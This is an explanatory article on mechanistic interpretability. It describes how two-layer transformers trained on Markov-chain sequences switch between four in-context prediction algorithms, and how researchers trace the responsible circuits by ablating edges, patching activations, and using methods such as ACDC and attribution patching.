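# Tracing circuits in small transformers, and why some algorithms need two layers

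## What a small transformer does and what counts as a circuit

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and outputs, at each position, a probability for every symbol that could come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, but nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such procedures from a network's internals. Much of this work begins with very small models because large language models are hard to analyze.

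Even a small network can learn more than one algorithm. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences of ten symbols. The network predicted the next symbol using one of four algorithms, depending on how varied the training data were and how long it had trained. This raises the questions of which parts of the network carry out each algorithm and how few layers are enough. Gibson and colleagues used two layers because that was the simplest architecture that had produced all four algorithms in experiments.

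### Sequences from Markov chains

The symbols in these experiments are the states of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current state. Take a chain with two states, 0 and 1. From 0 it moves to 1 with probability p = 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is; from 1 it moves to 0 with probability q = 0.3 and otherwise stays. The transition matrix T collects these numbers, here with one column for each current state:

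| | from 0 | from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| to 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| to 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Over a long run, the share of time the chain spends in each state approaches a fixed value. These shares form the stationary distribution π, which another step of the chain leaves unchanged, so Tπ = π. For two states, π = (q, p)/(p + q), which in this example is 0.6 for state 0 and 0.4 for state 1. As a check, state 0's share after one more step is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6.

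The stationary distribution leaves out the order of the states. State 1 makes up 40% of a long sequence, but its probability right after a 0 is only 20%. The usual measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the state that came next. Training lowers this same loss. On the example chain, a predictor with the full transition matrix has a loss of about 0.54 per step (using natural logarithms), and one with only the stationary distribution has a loss of about 0.67. Two of the four algorithms use the frequencies of single states, and the other two use neighbouring pairs.

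### Learning without changing the weights

If all the training data come from one chain, a network needs only the current state to predict the next one. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention with Markov* that a one-layer transformer can reach the lowest possible loss on a two-state chain this way, by storing the transition probabilities in its weights. They also trained such networks on the chain with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. The output of the part of the network that reads earlier states was only about 1% as long as the vector it was added to. Training does not always find this solution. On a chain with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, a version of the network that used the same weights for input and output got stuck predicting the stationary distribution, whatever the current state was.

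Gibson and colleagues drew K transition matrices at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of the K chains, with no label to indicate which. With many chains, the right prediction after a given state depends on which chain produced the sequence, and only the earlier states provide evidence about that. The network therefore has to adapt its predictions to each sequence without changing its weights.

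This ability is called in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues, who in 2020 applied it to language models that infer a new task from a few examples or an instruction in the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses it for a model that picks up new patterns from its prompt without any weight update, including patterns absent from its training data. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines it more widely as the use of earlier observations in a sequence to support later predictions, where the network has acquired this skill by training on many sequences. By this paper's criterion, data require in-context learning if an ideal predictor with access to the whole sequence so far does better than one with access only to the current observation and its position.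 Sequences meet this criterion if they come from an unidentified member of a set of Markov chains, but not if they come from a single known chain.

The wider definition suits the Markov experiments better because it describes behaviour without specifying the mechanism. One network might estimate transition probabilities from the sequence alone, which works even for chains that were not in its training data. Another might identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. Both adapt to context, but only the first learns anything new in Dherin and colleagues' sense.

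### One token's path through two layers

A token is one unit of input, here one state. Suppose the network has read n states and must predict the next. It first applies the embedding, a learned table that assigns each of the ten states a vector of 64 numbers. At this stage, the vector at position n encodes only which state is there.

The attention block then rescales the vector at every position to a standard mean and variance (layer normalisation) and multiplies each by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position n, the block takes the dot product of the query at n with the key at each position up to and including n, and divides by the square root of 64. This gives each position a score, which is higher when its key matches the query. The dot product also includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, so the score can reflect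 how far back a state lies as well as which state it is.

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output at position n is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

Att(n) = A(n,1)·v(1) + A(n,2)·v(2) + … + A(n,n)·v(n)

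Here A(n,i) is the weight that position n gives to position i, and v(i) is the value vector at i. If all the scores are equal, the output is the average of the value vectors in the sequence so far. If one position's score is far above the rest, the output is close to a copy of that position's value vector. Trained networks use both extremes.

The MLP block, a small feedforward network, comes after attention. It expands the vector at position n to 256 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result back to 64. It uses the same weights at every position and takes only that position's vector as input. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about earlier states that the network uses at position n must have arrived through an attention block. The MLP adds nonlinearity. With the attention weights held fixed, attention can only sum contributions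 from separate states, whereas an MLP can respond to a particular combination of two states in a way that no sum of separate responses would match.

Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. The second layer repeats the two operations with weights of its own, so the vector at position n ends up as a sum of five terms:

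final vector = embedding + Att1 + MLP1 + Att2 + MLP2

A final matrix, the readout, converts these 64 numbers into ten scores, one for each state, and a softmax turns the scores into the probabilities of the next state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the same sum for transformers of any depth. In large models, each attention block usually contains many attention heads. These heads work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and their outputs also add up. Each block in Gibson and colleagues' network has a single head.

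### Heads that read what other heads wrote

This way of reading transformers comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Researchers had already looked for circuits in networks that classify images. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied the approach to language models, starting with very small ones. They left out the MLP blocks, so each "layer" in their work contains only attention.

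A zero-layer transformer passes each token from the embedding straight to the readout. No information moves between positions, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This predicts text poorly, though it would be enough to predict a single Markov chain as well as possible.

With one attention layer, a head can also use an earlier token to change the prediction. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", the head can raise the probability of "mind". Where the head attends depends on both the earlier token and the current one, but its effect on the prediction once it attends depends only on the earlier token. As a result, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found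 many such errors in the weights of their trained models.

A second attention layer makes composition possible, in which a later head reads what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream. In the first layer, the key at position i can depend only on the token at i and its position, because the stream holds nothing else yet. Suppose a first-layer head copies the previous token into each position. A second-layer key at position i can then encode the token at i − 1, and a query built from the current token can match every position where that previous token is the same as the current one. Those positions hold the tokens that followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer heads that work this way induction heads, and found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

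This is composition through keys. A later head can also build its queries or values from an earlier head's output. Changing the queries also affects where the later head attends, while changing the values affects what it passes on. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined in detail, all the important composition was through keys.

They acknowledged that omitting the MLP blocks was a major weakness, since these blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Gibson and colleagues' network includes MLPs, which hold an even larger share of each layer's weights, 8 in every 11. This allows more routes for composition, because MLP1 sits between the two attention blocks. Att2 can build its queries, keys and values from what MLP1 computes at each position, including nonlinear combinations of states that no attention-only model could supply.

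### From blocks to circuits

Since every block adds to a common sum and every later block reads that sum, we can draw the network as a graph. The two-layer transformer has six nodes: the embedding, Att1, MLP1, Att2, MLP2 and the readout. Each node has an edge to every later node, for a total of fifteen. A one-layer transformer has four nodes and six edges, none of which connects two attention blocks.

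A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out a given behaviour, but definitions vary in strictness. Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a subgraph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, requires the subgraph to be causally responsible for the behaviour. This matters because a block can contain information about the right answer that the rest of the network never uses. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) is stricter and defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. A subgraph is faithful if the behaviour survives when researchers corrupt everything outside it. Without some limit on size, the entire network would count as the circuit for everything it does.

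In practice, how much to include in the smallest faithful subgraph is partly a matter of judgement. Faithfulness rises quickly as researchers add the most important connections, but it becomes complete only after they have added many that hardly matter. Most therefore stop earlier and accept a smaller circuit that reproduces nearly all of the behaviour.

A circuit is also specific to a behaviour, so one network can contain several circuits, which may share blocks. Some researchers trace the computation behind a single prediction, but Gibson and colleagues looked for circuits that account for a network's predictions across a whole distribution of sequences, one for each of the four algorithms. Most of their nodes are whole blocks, though they treat the queries, keys and values of each attention block separately. A graph this coarse shows the route that information takes through the network.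 Finding out what each block computes from the information it receives takes experiments on the vectors themselves.

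## Four ways to predict the next state, and how to tell which one a network uses

### Training on a fixed set of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues identified the four algorithms and designed the task that Gibson and colleagues later adopted. The number of training chains, K, controls how varied the data are.

Gibson and colleagues drew each column of their ten-state transition matrices from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that all lists of ten probabilities that add up to 1 were equally likely. Each chain therefore has 90 free probabilities, nine for each current state. For each training sequence, they drew the first state from the chosen chain's stationary distribution and ran the chain for 256 states.

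The network is the two-layer transformer from the previous section. It was trained for a million steps, each on 128 fresh sequences, so it had almost no chance to memorise any sequence, but it could memorise the chains. Gibson and colleagues trained separate networks on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 chains, and each larger set included the smaller ones. Park and colleagues had used sequences of 512 states and between 4 and 2,048 chains. Both groups also tested their networks on new chains drawn from the same Dirichlet distribution as the training chains.

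### The four predictors

An ideal predictor for this task follows Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, which says which chains are possible and how likely each one is. It then reweights the chains by how well each explains the context, and averages their predictions under the new weights. Two choices give four versions of this procedure:

- The prior can cover only the K training chains (memorising, "Mem") or every chain that the Dirichlet distribution could produce (generalising, "Gen").
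- The evidence from the context can be how often each state occurred ("1") or how often each pair of neighbouring states occurred ("2").

For the two generalising predictors, the average works out to simple counting. Let n be the length of the context, c the current state, x a possible next state and C the number of states. Then the probability of x is

1-Gen: (number of times x occurred + 1) / (n + C)

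2-Gen: (number of times x followed c + 1) / (number of times any state followed c + C)

The added 1 and C come from the prior. They act like one extra observation of each possible outcome, so no outcome gets a probability of zero, and they matter less as the context grows. The 2-Gen formula is exact for these data, but the 1-Gen formula is an approximation because nobody has an exact expression for how the stationary distributions of such random chains are distributed.

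The two memorising predictors give each training chain k a weight w(k), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With s(1), …, s(n) for the states in the context, π for a chain's stationary distribution and T for its transition probabilities, the weights are proportional to

1-Mem: π(s(1)) · π(s(2)) · … · π(s(n))

2-Mem: π(s(1)) · T(s(1)→s(2)) · … · T(s(n−1)→s(n))

Both then make their prediction in the same way, by averaging the stored transition probabilities:

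probability of x = w(1)·T₁(c→x) + … + w(K)·T_K(c→x)

1-Mem identifies the chain without using the order of the states, but it still uses the current state to look up the prediction. The "1" describes only the evidence it takes from the context to identify the chain.

The four methods give different predictions in a small example. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. Chain P moves from A to B with probability 0.5 and from B to A with probability 1. Chain Q moves from A to B with probability 0.25 and from B to A with probability 0.5. Both chains spend two thirds of their time in A. The context is AABAABA, and the predictor must give the probability that B comes next.

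| Predictor | Park and colleagues' name | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Uni-Inf | (2 + 1) / (7 + 2) | 0.333 |
| 2-Gen | Bi-Inf | (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) | 0.5 |
| 1-Mem | Uni-Ret | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2-Mem | Bi-Ret | 0.877 × 0.5 + 0.123 × 0.25 | about 0.469 |

B makes up two of the seven states, which gives the 1-Gen result. For 2-Gen, A occurs five times, but the last A has no successor yet, and B follows two of the other four. Under 1-Mem, P and Q each keep a weight of one half because they have the same stationary distribution. 2-Mem multiplies the probabilities of the six transitions. The product is 0.0625 under P and about 0.0088 under Q, so P gets a weight of 0.877.

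If P kept producing states, 2-Gen and 2-Mem would both approach the correct value of 0.5 after an A, while 1-Gen would approach one third and 1-Mem would stay at 0.375. In the experiments, two randomly drawn chains almost never have exactly the same stationary distribution, so 1-Mem does eventually identify the chain, but it needs much more evidence. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 training chains, 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states and 1-Mem after about 1,000. 2-Gen takes about 10,000 states to become comparable to 2-Mem because it has to estimate every transition probability from the context alone.

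As the number of chains, K, grows, more of them have similar stationary distributions, and 1-Mem's loss on 256-state sequences rises until it exceeds 2-Gen's. The losses of the other three predictors hardly change. On the training chains, 2-Mem has the lowest loss throughout, provided it can store all K matrices perfectly.

This advantage reverses on new chains. If a new chain always moved from A to B, 2-Gen's predicted probability of B after A would approach 1, whereas neither memorising predictor in the example could exceed 0.5, the highest value in its stored chains. A longer context can even make memorising predictors worse on new chains, because they converge on the single stored chain that fits best. Park and colleagues found that with ten states, this chain usually predicts worse than the average of all the stored chains.

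### Comparing predictions

To find out which algorithm a network follows, Gibson and colleagues gave the same sequences to the network and the four predictors, then used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the network's predictions were from each predictor's. If a predictor gives state x the probability p(x) and the network gives it q(x), the divergence is the sum over all states of p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two give every state the same probability.

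Suppose that a network gives B a probability of 0.5 after AABAABA. Its divergence is 0 from 2-Gen, 0.002 from 2-Mem, 0.032 from 1-Mem and 0.057 from 1-Gen. The result fits 2-Gen, but 2-Mem is so close that this sequence can barely tell them apart. On training chains with a long context, the two will usually agree, since both approach the true transition probabilities. Sequences from new chains pull them apart. Gibson and colleagues therefore averaged the divergence over all positions in the sequence and gave equal weight to training chains and new chains:

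D = ½ (average divergence on training chains) + ½ (average divergence on new chains)

For almost every value of K and stage of training, D was small for one of the four predictors. The loss curves were consistent with this, since they plateaued close to the predictors' own losses. The comparison is less clear for the two single-state predictors, 1-Gen and 1-Mem, when K is large, because both then give probabilities close to uniform and a network can match both at once.

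Even an exact match leaves some ambiguity. In the example, 1-Mem predicts 0.375 by giving P and Q equal weight, but a predictor certain of a single chain with a probability of 0.375 would give the same answer. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call such comparisons fragile for this reason. They instead have the network generate many continuations of a sequence, feeding each sampled state back in as input, and calculate a transition matrix from each completed sequence. The spread of these matrices estimates the network's implicit weighting of possible chains, which a single prediction does not show. They applied the method to Markov chains and two other tasks. As in the earlier work, networks shifted from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks grew, and some generalised for a while before they memorised.

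### Shuffling the context and searching for stored chains

Park and colleagues also devised two tests that do not depend on the exact formulas. To find out whether a network uses pairs, they shuffled the states in the context, which changes their order but not how often each occurs. In the example, AABAABA might become AAAABBA. 1-Gen and 1-Mem still give 0.333 and 0.375. 2-Gen drops from 0.5 to 0.333, because only one of the four transitions from A now leads to B. 2-Mem drops from 0.469 to 0.25, because chain P never produces two Bs in a row and so loses all its weight. Park and colleagues divided the increase in the network's error after shuffling by the error of a predictor that knows only the stationary distribution. This gives a score from 0 (no use of order) to 1.

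The other test measures bias towards the training chains. Park and colleagues gave the network sequences from a new chain and built a transition matrix from its predictions after each state. They then compared this matrix with the training matrices and with an equally large set of new random ones. The matrix should be about equally close to both sets if the network only counts, but closer to the training set if it retrieves stored chains. Together, the scores from the two tests divided the networks into four groups, and the KL divergences from the four predictors confirmed the division.

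Some of the stored chains are visible in the weights. Each neuron in MLP2 adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Park and colleagues used the readout to convert each vector into a set of next-state probabilities, then looked for the neuron closest to each of 100 randomly chosen sets of transition probabilities. In a network trained on 4 chains, the average divergence from the closest neuron was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for new ones. The figures were 0.11 and 0.13 with 64 chains, and 0.17 and 0.18 with 2,048. MLP2 has 256 neurons, while 64 chains already have 640 sets of transition probabilities, so any storage at that scale has to combine neurons. The shrinking difference therefore does not by itself show that the network stores less.

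### What the attention blocks attend to

All of these tests except the neuron search rely on the network's output. Gibson and colleagues added four measurements of the attention weights, averaged over many sequences from the training chains.

**Previous-state attention** is the average attention weight from each position to the one just before it. It is 1 if the block attends only to the previous state and close to 0 if it spreads its attention evenly over a long sequence. A network cannot use pairs unless some attention block combines information from neighbouring states, and in these networks the first block always did this.

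**Induction attention** is the total weight that a position gives to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state. In AABAABA, the current state is the final A, so these are positions 2, 3, 5 and 6, which hold A, B, A and B. Half of them are B, and 2-Gen computes this frequency before adding the prior. High induction attention in the second layer is characteristic of 2-Gen.

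The other two measurements are the **effective number of positions attended to** in each layer. This is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ A·ln A, of the attention weights A at the end of the sequence. It ranges from 1, when all the weight is on one position, to 256, when the weight is spread equally over all 256 positions. The weights 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 from the softmax example give about 1.9.

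While a network follows 1-Gen or 1-Mem, its first layer attends to many positions and gives little weight to the previous one. When the network switches to a pair-based algorithm, 2-Gen or 2-Mem, previous-state attention rises sharply and the effective number of positions the first layer attends to falls steeply. The two pair-based algorithms differ in the second layer. Induction attention is high in 2-Gen, where the second layer attends to fewer positions, but stays low in 2-Mem, where that layer spreads its attention across the sequence. Park and colleagues had seen the same progression, from 1-Gen to 2-Gen to 2-Mem, in a network trained on 64 chains.

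The attention measurements agree with the comparison of predictions, although the two use different data from the network. The attention measurements cannot distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem, because both average over single states in the first layer and differ in what happens to that average afterwards. Attention weights also show only where a block gets its information, not whether later blocks use its output.

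### The map of phases

On a plot of K and training time, each algorithm occupies a continuous region, which Gibson and colleagues call a phase. Every network starts with 1-Gen regardless of K, and what it does next depends on two thresholds.

| Number of training chains | Algorithms in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| Below K1* | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| Between K1* and K2* | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, eventually 2-Mem |
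| Above K2* | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, which remains |

K1* is the number of chains, K, above which the network uses 2-Gen at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues counted a network as having reached 2-Gen if induction attention in its second layer ever exceeded 0.45, and estimated K1* at about 94. Above this threshold, the training step at which 2-Gen appears does not depend on K. K2* is the number of chains above which the network never leaves 2-Gen. This is harder to measure, because a network that still follows 2-Gen when training stops might have changed later. Gibson and colleagues recorded how long networks took to reach a training loss below that of 2-Gen, which requires memorising, and extrapolated to the K at which this time becomes infinite, about 7,000. K1* reflects which circuit forms first, and K2* probably reflects how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

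Between the thresholds, the network learns to generalise and then loses the ability, while its training loss keeps falling. Park and colleagues showed this with an input that no training chain was likely to produce, the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2. In the 2-Gen phase, the network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After it entered the 2-Mem phase, it followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to one third.

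The same four phases appeared when Gibson and colleagues varied the architecture and the data, except in a one-layer network, which never reached 2-Gen or 2-Mem. But the boundaries between the phases vary widely. When Park and colleagues made the network's vectors four times as wide while keeping estimated computation constant, 2-Gen required 16 times as many chains. With two states instead of ten, there is far less to store for each chain, and 2-Gen hardly ever appeared even with 2,048 chains. A value such as 94 therefore applies only to one combination of network, data and training procedure.

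### Mixtures of algorithms

Some of the transitions are gradual, so at some stages no single predictor describes the network. Park and colleagues therefore modelled its output at every stage as a weighted average of all four predictors. The weights were non-negative and added up to 1, and were chosen to minimise the squared difference between this average and the network's probabilities on sequences from the training chains. A large set of sequences can determine the weights, but a single prediction cannot, because many different mixtures would produce the same number.

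The fit was close, with a remaining squared error of around 0.001 that rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. In a network trained on 64 chains, the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly to 2-Mem. The fitted weights also reproduced the rise and fall in performance on new chains, although Park and colleagues had fitted them only to training chains.

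An average of four predictors might fit well simply because it is flexible, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with arbitrary predictors, such as one that always expects state 0. With four of these alone, the weights stayed largely constant through training and no phases appeared. When they combined all eight predictors, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a less flexible average, with only one memorising and one generalising predictor, on three other tasks (drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification). They calculated the mixing weight from a formula that balances each predictor's loss against its complexity and has three adjustable constants, whereas Park and colleagues had fitted the weights anew at each stage. The formula predicted the networks' outputs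 almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used to set the constants.

These results describe only the network's output. A network can output a weighted average of the predictors without computing each one separately and adding them up. The one consistent discrepancy Park and colleagues found was that their networks did slightly better on new chains than the fitted mixture predicted. They suggested that a network might rely more on 2-Mem for sequences from its training chains than for other sequences, which a mixture with fixed weights cannot capture.

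*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports such a division in small transformers, including a six-layer one trained on chains with six states. If a network had trained on enough different chains, it could both retrieve stored chains when a sequence came from its training set and estimate transition probabilities from the context when the chain was new. On Gibson and colleagues' measure, such a network would resemble 2-Mem on training chains and 2-Gen on new ones. Averaging the divergence over both kinds of chain would hide the division, so it shows up only when researchers report the two values separately.

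## How a circuit is traced by cutting connections

Attention weights cannot show whether the rest of the network uses what a block reads, so Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between blocks one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. If cutting a connection barely changes the predictions, that connection is probably not part of the circuit. The result depends on what counts as one connection and on what replaces the missing information.

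### From 15 edges to 23

The graph of the two-layer network has 15 edges between whole blocks, one for each term that a node reads from the residual stream. Each edge covers all positions in the sequence.

In this graph an attention block is a single node, so cutting the edge from MLP1 to Att2, for example, changes both which positions Att2 attends to and what information it passes on from them. A circuit that needed MLP1 only for choosing positions would therefore look the same as one that needed it only for content.

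Gibson and colleagues therefore split each attention block into three operations: computing the queries, computing the keys, and averaging along the sequence. Queries and keys serve only inside the block, so they have incoming edges but no outgoing ones. The averaging step is linear once the attention weights are fixed, which means that Att2's output separates into three vectors, one for each term that Att2 read:

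Att2 = Att2(embedding) + Att2(Att1) + Att2(MLP1)

Att2(MLP1), for example, is the weighted average of what MLP1 wrote at each position. Each of the three vectors has one edge to MLP2 and another to the readout. Att1 reads only the embedding, so its output is not split.

| Receiving node | Edges between whole blocks | Edges after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Att1 | 1 | 2 (one for queries, one for keys) |
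| MLP1 | 2 | 2 |
| Att2 | 3 | 6 (three for queries, three for keys) |
| MLP2 | 4 | 6 |
| Readout | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 23 |

The count excludes edges into the values because they would be redundant. Removing MLP1 from Att2's values has the same effect as cutting both edges that leave Att2(MLP1).

Layer normalisation complicates the split because it divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation, so normalising the parts separately and then adding them does not give the same result as normalising their sum. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and that the embedding contributes (3, −3) and MLP1 contributes (1, −1). The sum is (4, −4), its standard deviation is 4, and normalisation turns it into (1, −1). Normalised separately, each part would also become (1, −1), and they would add up to (2, −2). Gibson and colleagues avoid this by calculating the mean and variance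 once, from the full sum, and using them for every part. Dividing each part by 4 gives (0.75, −0.75) and (0.25, −0.25), which add up to (1, −1).

When they cut an edge, they likewise normalise the receiving block's altered input with the statistics of the original input. Otherwise, removing a large vector could lower the standard deviation and magnify the rest of the block's input. The measured effect would then include a change in all the other edges.

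### The procedure

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for 1-Gen and 2-Gen in networks trained on 1,024 chains, and those for 1-Mem and 2-Mem in networks trained on 32. They chose the point in training at which the network's predictions were closest to the predictor in question, except for 2-Mem, where they used the end of training. The tracing then went as follows:

1. Run the intact network on 512 sequences, and store its predictions and the vector on every edge at every position.
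2. Choose an edge and average its vector over the 512 sequences, separately for each position.
3. Run the network again on the same sequences, but give the receiving node this average in place of the actual vector. Other nodes that read from the same source still get the actual vector.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the intact network's predictions and the altered ones, averaged over the batch. This is the edge's importance.
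5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 23 edges.
6. Normalise the importances and keep the edges above 0.25. These edges form a prototype circuit.
7. Cut all the other edges at the same time, again using batch averages, and measure the divergence.
8. Add or remove single edges to check that the circuit lacks nothing important and contains nothing unnecessary, and correct it where needed.

Suppose the receiving node normally reads a total of x at some position, and v of that comes from the source. If v̄ is the average of v over the batch, the node reads x − v + v̄ in step 3.

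When the edge from the embedding to MLP1 is cut, MLP1 receives the same averaged embedding at position 100 in all 512 sequences, even though their states there differ. It can then get information about the current state only through Att1. Att2 and the readout still receive the correct embedding. Any change in MLP1's output also affects the later blocks that receive it, so the importance of an edge includes its indirect effects.

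The average keeps the part of the vector that is the same in every sequence. Replacing the vector with zeros would remove that part, and later blocks may rely on it even though it carries no information about the particular sequence. However, the average may be a vector that the network never produces. For instance, the average of ten embeddings is not the embedding of any state.

The divergence in step 4 compares the circuit with the intact network, not with 2-Gen or any other ideal predictor. A good circuit should therefore reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes.

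Measuring all 23 importances takes 24 runs of the batch, including one with the network intact. Testing every possible circuit would take 2²³ runs, or about 8.4 million. Steps 7 and 8 test only the prototype and circuits close to it, so they cannot rule out that a very different set of edges would work as well.

### When single cuts mislead

Only the prototype for 1-Gen needed no correction.

| Circuit | Edge removed | Edge added |
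|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | none | none |
| 2-Gen | MLP1 → MLP2 | Att2(MLP1) → readout |
| 1-Mem | none | Att2(MLP1) → readout |
| 2-Mem | embedding → readout | none |

The edge from Att2(MLP1) to the readout had fallen below the threshold in two networks, but adding it significantly improved the 2-Gen circuit. Redundancy can cause this kind of error. Suppose a network gives state B a probability of 0.9 as long as at least one of two edges is intact, and 0.5 if both are cut. Cutting either edge alone changes nothing, so both have an importance of zero and the prototype contains neither. When step 7 cuts them together, the divergence is 0.37. Adding either one back repairs the circuit. In the Markov networks, Att2(MLP1) can reach the readout directly or through MLP2, and one route may have made up for the loss of the other.

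The two edges that Gibson and colleagues removed had the opposite problem. They looked important, but the circuit worked without them. This can happen when an edge counteracts several weaker ones. Suppose one edge lowers B's score and four others each raise it by a quarter as much, so they cancel out and B's probability is 0.5. Cutting the strong edge raises the probability to 0.9, a divergence of 0.51. Cutting one of the weak edges lowers it only to 0.37, a divergence of 0.04. The threshold then keeps the strong edge and discards the weak ones, and the resulting circuit gives B a probability of 0.1. Removing the strong edge as well returns the probability to the correct value of 0.5.

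In both examples, an edge's importance depends on which other edges are intact. The single-edge changes in step 8 can correct a resulting error only if one change is enough. If a circuit lacks two edges that help only together, adding either one alone makes no difference.

### Patching and pruning

The procedure is a variant of activation patching, in which researchers replace the output of a component and measure the effect on the model's answer. The replacement usually comes from running the model on a second input that differs from the original in some chosen respect. A standard test for language models is indirect object identification (IOI), with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers change a name in the sentence, run the model on the altered version, and copy the output of one attention head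 into the original run. If this makes the model less likely to predict "Mary", the prediction depended on that head. They can also copy the head's output from the original run into the altered one to see how much of the correct behaviour it restores.

The choice of second sentence partly determines what the test measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that swapping in a random name turns IOI into the task of preferring the correct name to a random one. The batch average used for the Markov networks needs no second sequence, but it does not isolate any particular difference between inputs.

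Activation patching changes what every later block receives from the patched component. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed path patching, which replaces the activation only along a chosen connection. Gibson and colleagues describe their method as similar.

At first, researchers had to choose by hand which connections to test. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), published by Conmy and colleagues in the same year, made the search systematic. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. It patches each edge and permanently removes it if the effect is below a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and tests those further upstream.

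ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place, so it handles redundancy differently from step 5 of Gibson and colleagues' procedure. In the example with two redundant edges, ACDC would remove whichever edge it tested first. Cutting the other edge would then have its full effect, so ACDC would keep it. The drawback is that the circuit depends on the order of the tests.

One check on ACDC used a circuit that researchers had already worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The circuit completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit.

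### Estimating the effect of a cut

A graph with 32,000 edges makes separate tests expensive. Edge attribution patching (EAP), developed by Syed and colleagues, estimates the effects of all edges together instead of measuring them. It runs the model once on the original input and once on the altered one, then uses a backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, to find how sensitive the answer is to a small change on each edge. The estimated effect of an edge is

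gradient × (vector on the original input − vector on the altered input)

where the gradient is that sensitivity, and the product is a dot product of two vectors. This would be exact if the answer depended linearly on the vector.

When the model's score does not depend linearly on the value an edge carries, EAP's estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an edge carries a single number h, and the score for the right answer equals h up to h = 1 and stays at 1 above that. If h is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But at h = 3 a small change in h does not change the score, so the gradient is 0 and EAP estimates an effect of 0.

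EAP-IG, a later version, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 3, so the average is one third, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. The actual method is less exact because, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, it takes its steps between the input embeddings rather than between the two vectors on each edge. It also misses redundant edges, because if two edges can replace each other, cutting either one alone has no effect, and even an exact estimate gives each a score of zero.

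Another group of methods trains a mask, which gives each edge a number that controls how much of the original vector gets through. Training pushes the masked model to behave like the intact one while closing as many edges as possible. All the cuts act together, so the mask can reflect how edges interact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one such method, edge pruning, found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP, with less than half as many edges. Barez and colleagues caution that the training adds randomness and depends on settings such as the learning rate.

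| Method | What it replaces | Usual replacement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | a component's output | value from another input | at least one run per component |
| Path patching | the vector on one connection | value from another input | at least one run per connection |
| Gibson and colleagues | one edge, then all edges outside the circuit | batch average | one run per edge, plus refinement |
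| ACDC | one edge after another, with earlier cuts kept | value from another input | at least one run per edge tested |
| EAP | nothing (estimates the effect) | not applicable | two forward passes and one backward |
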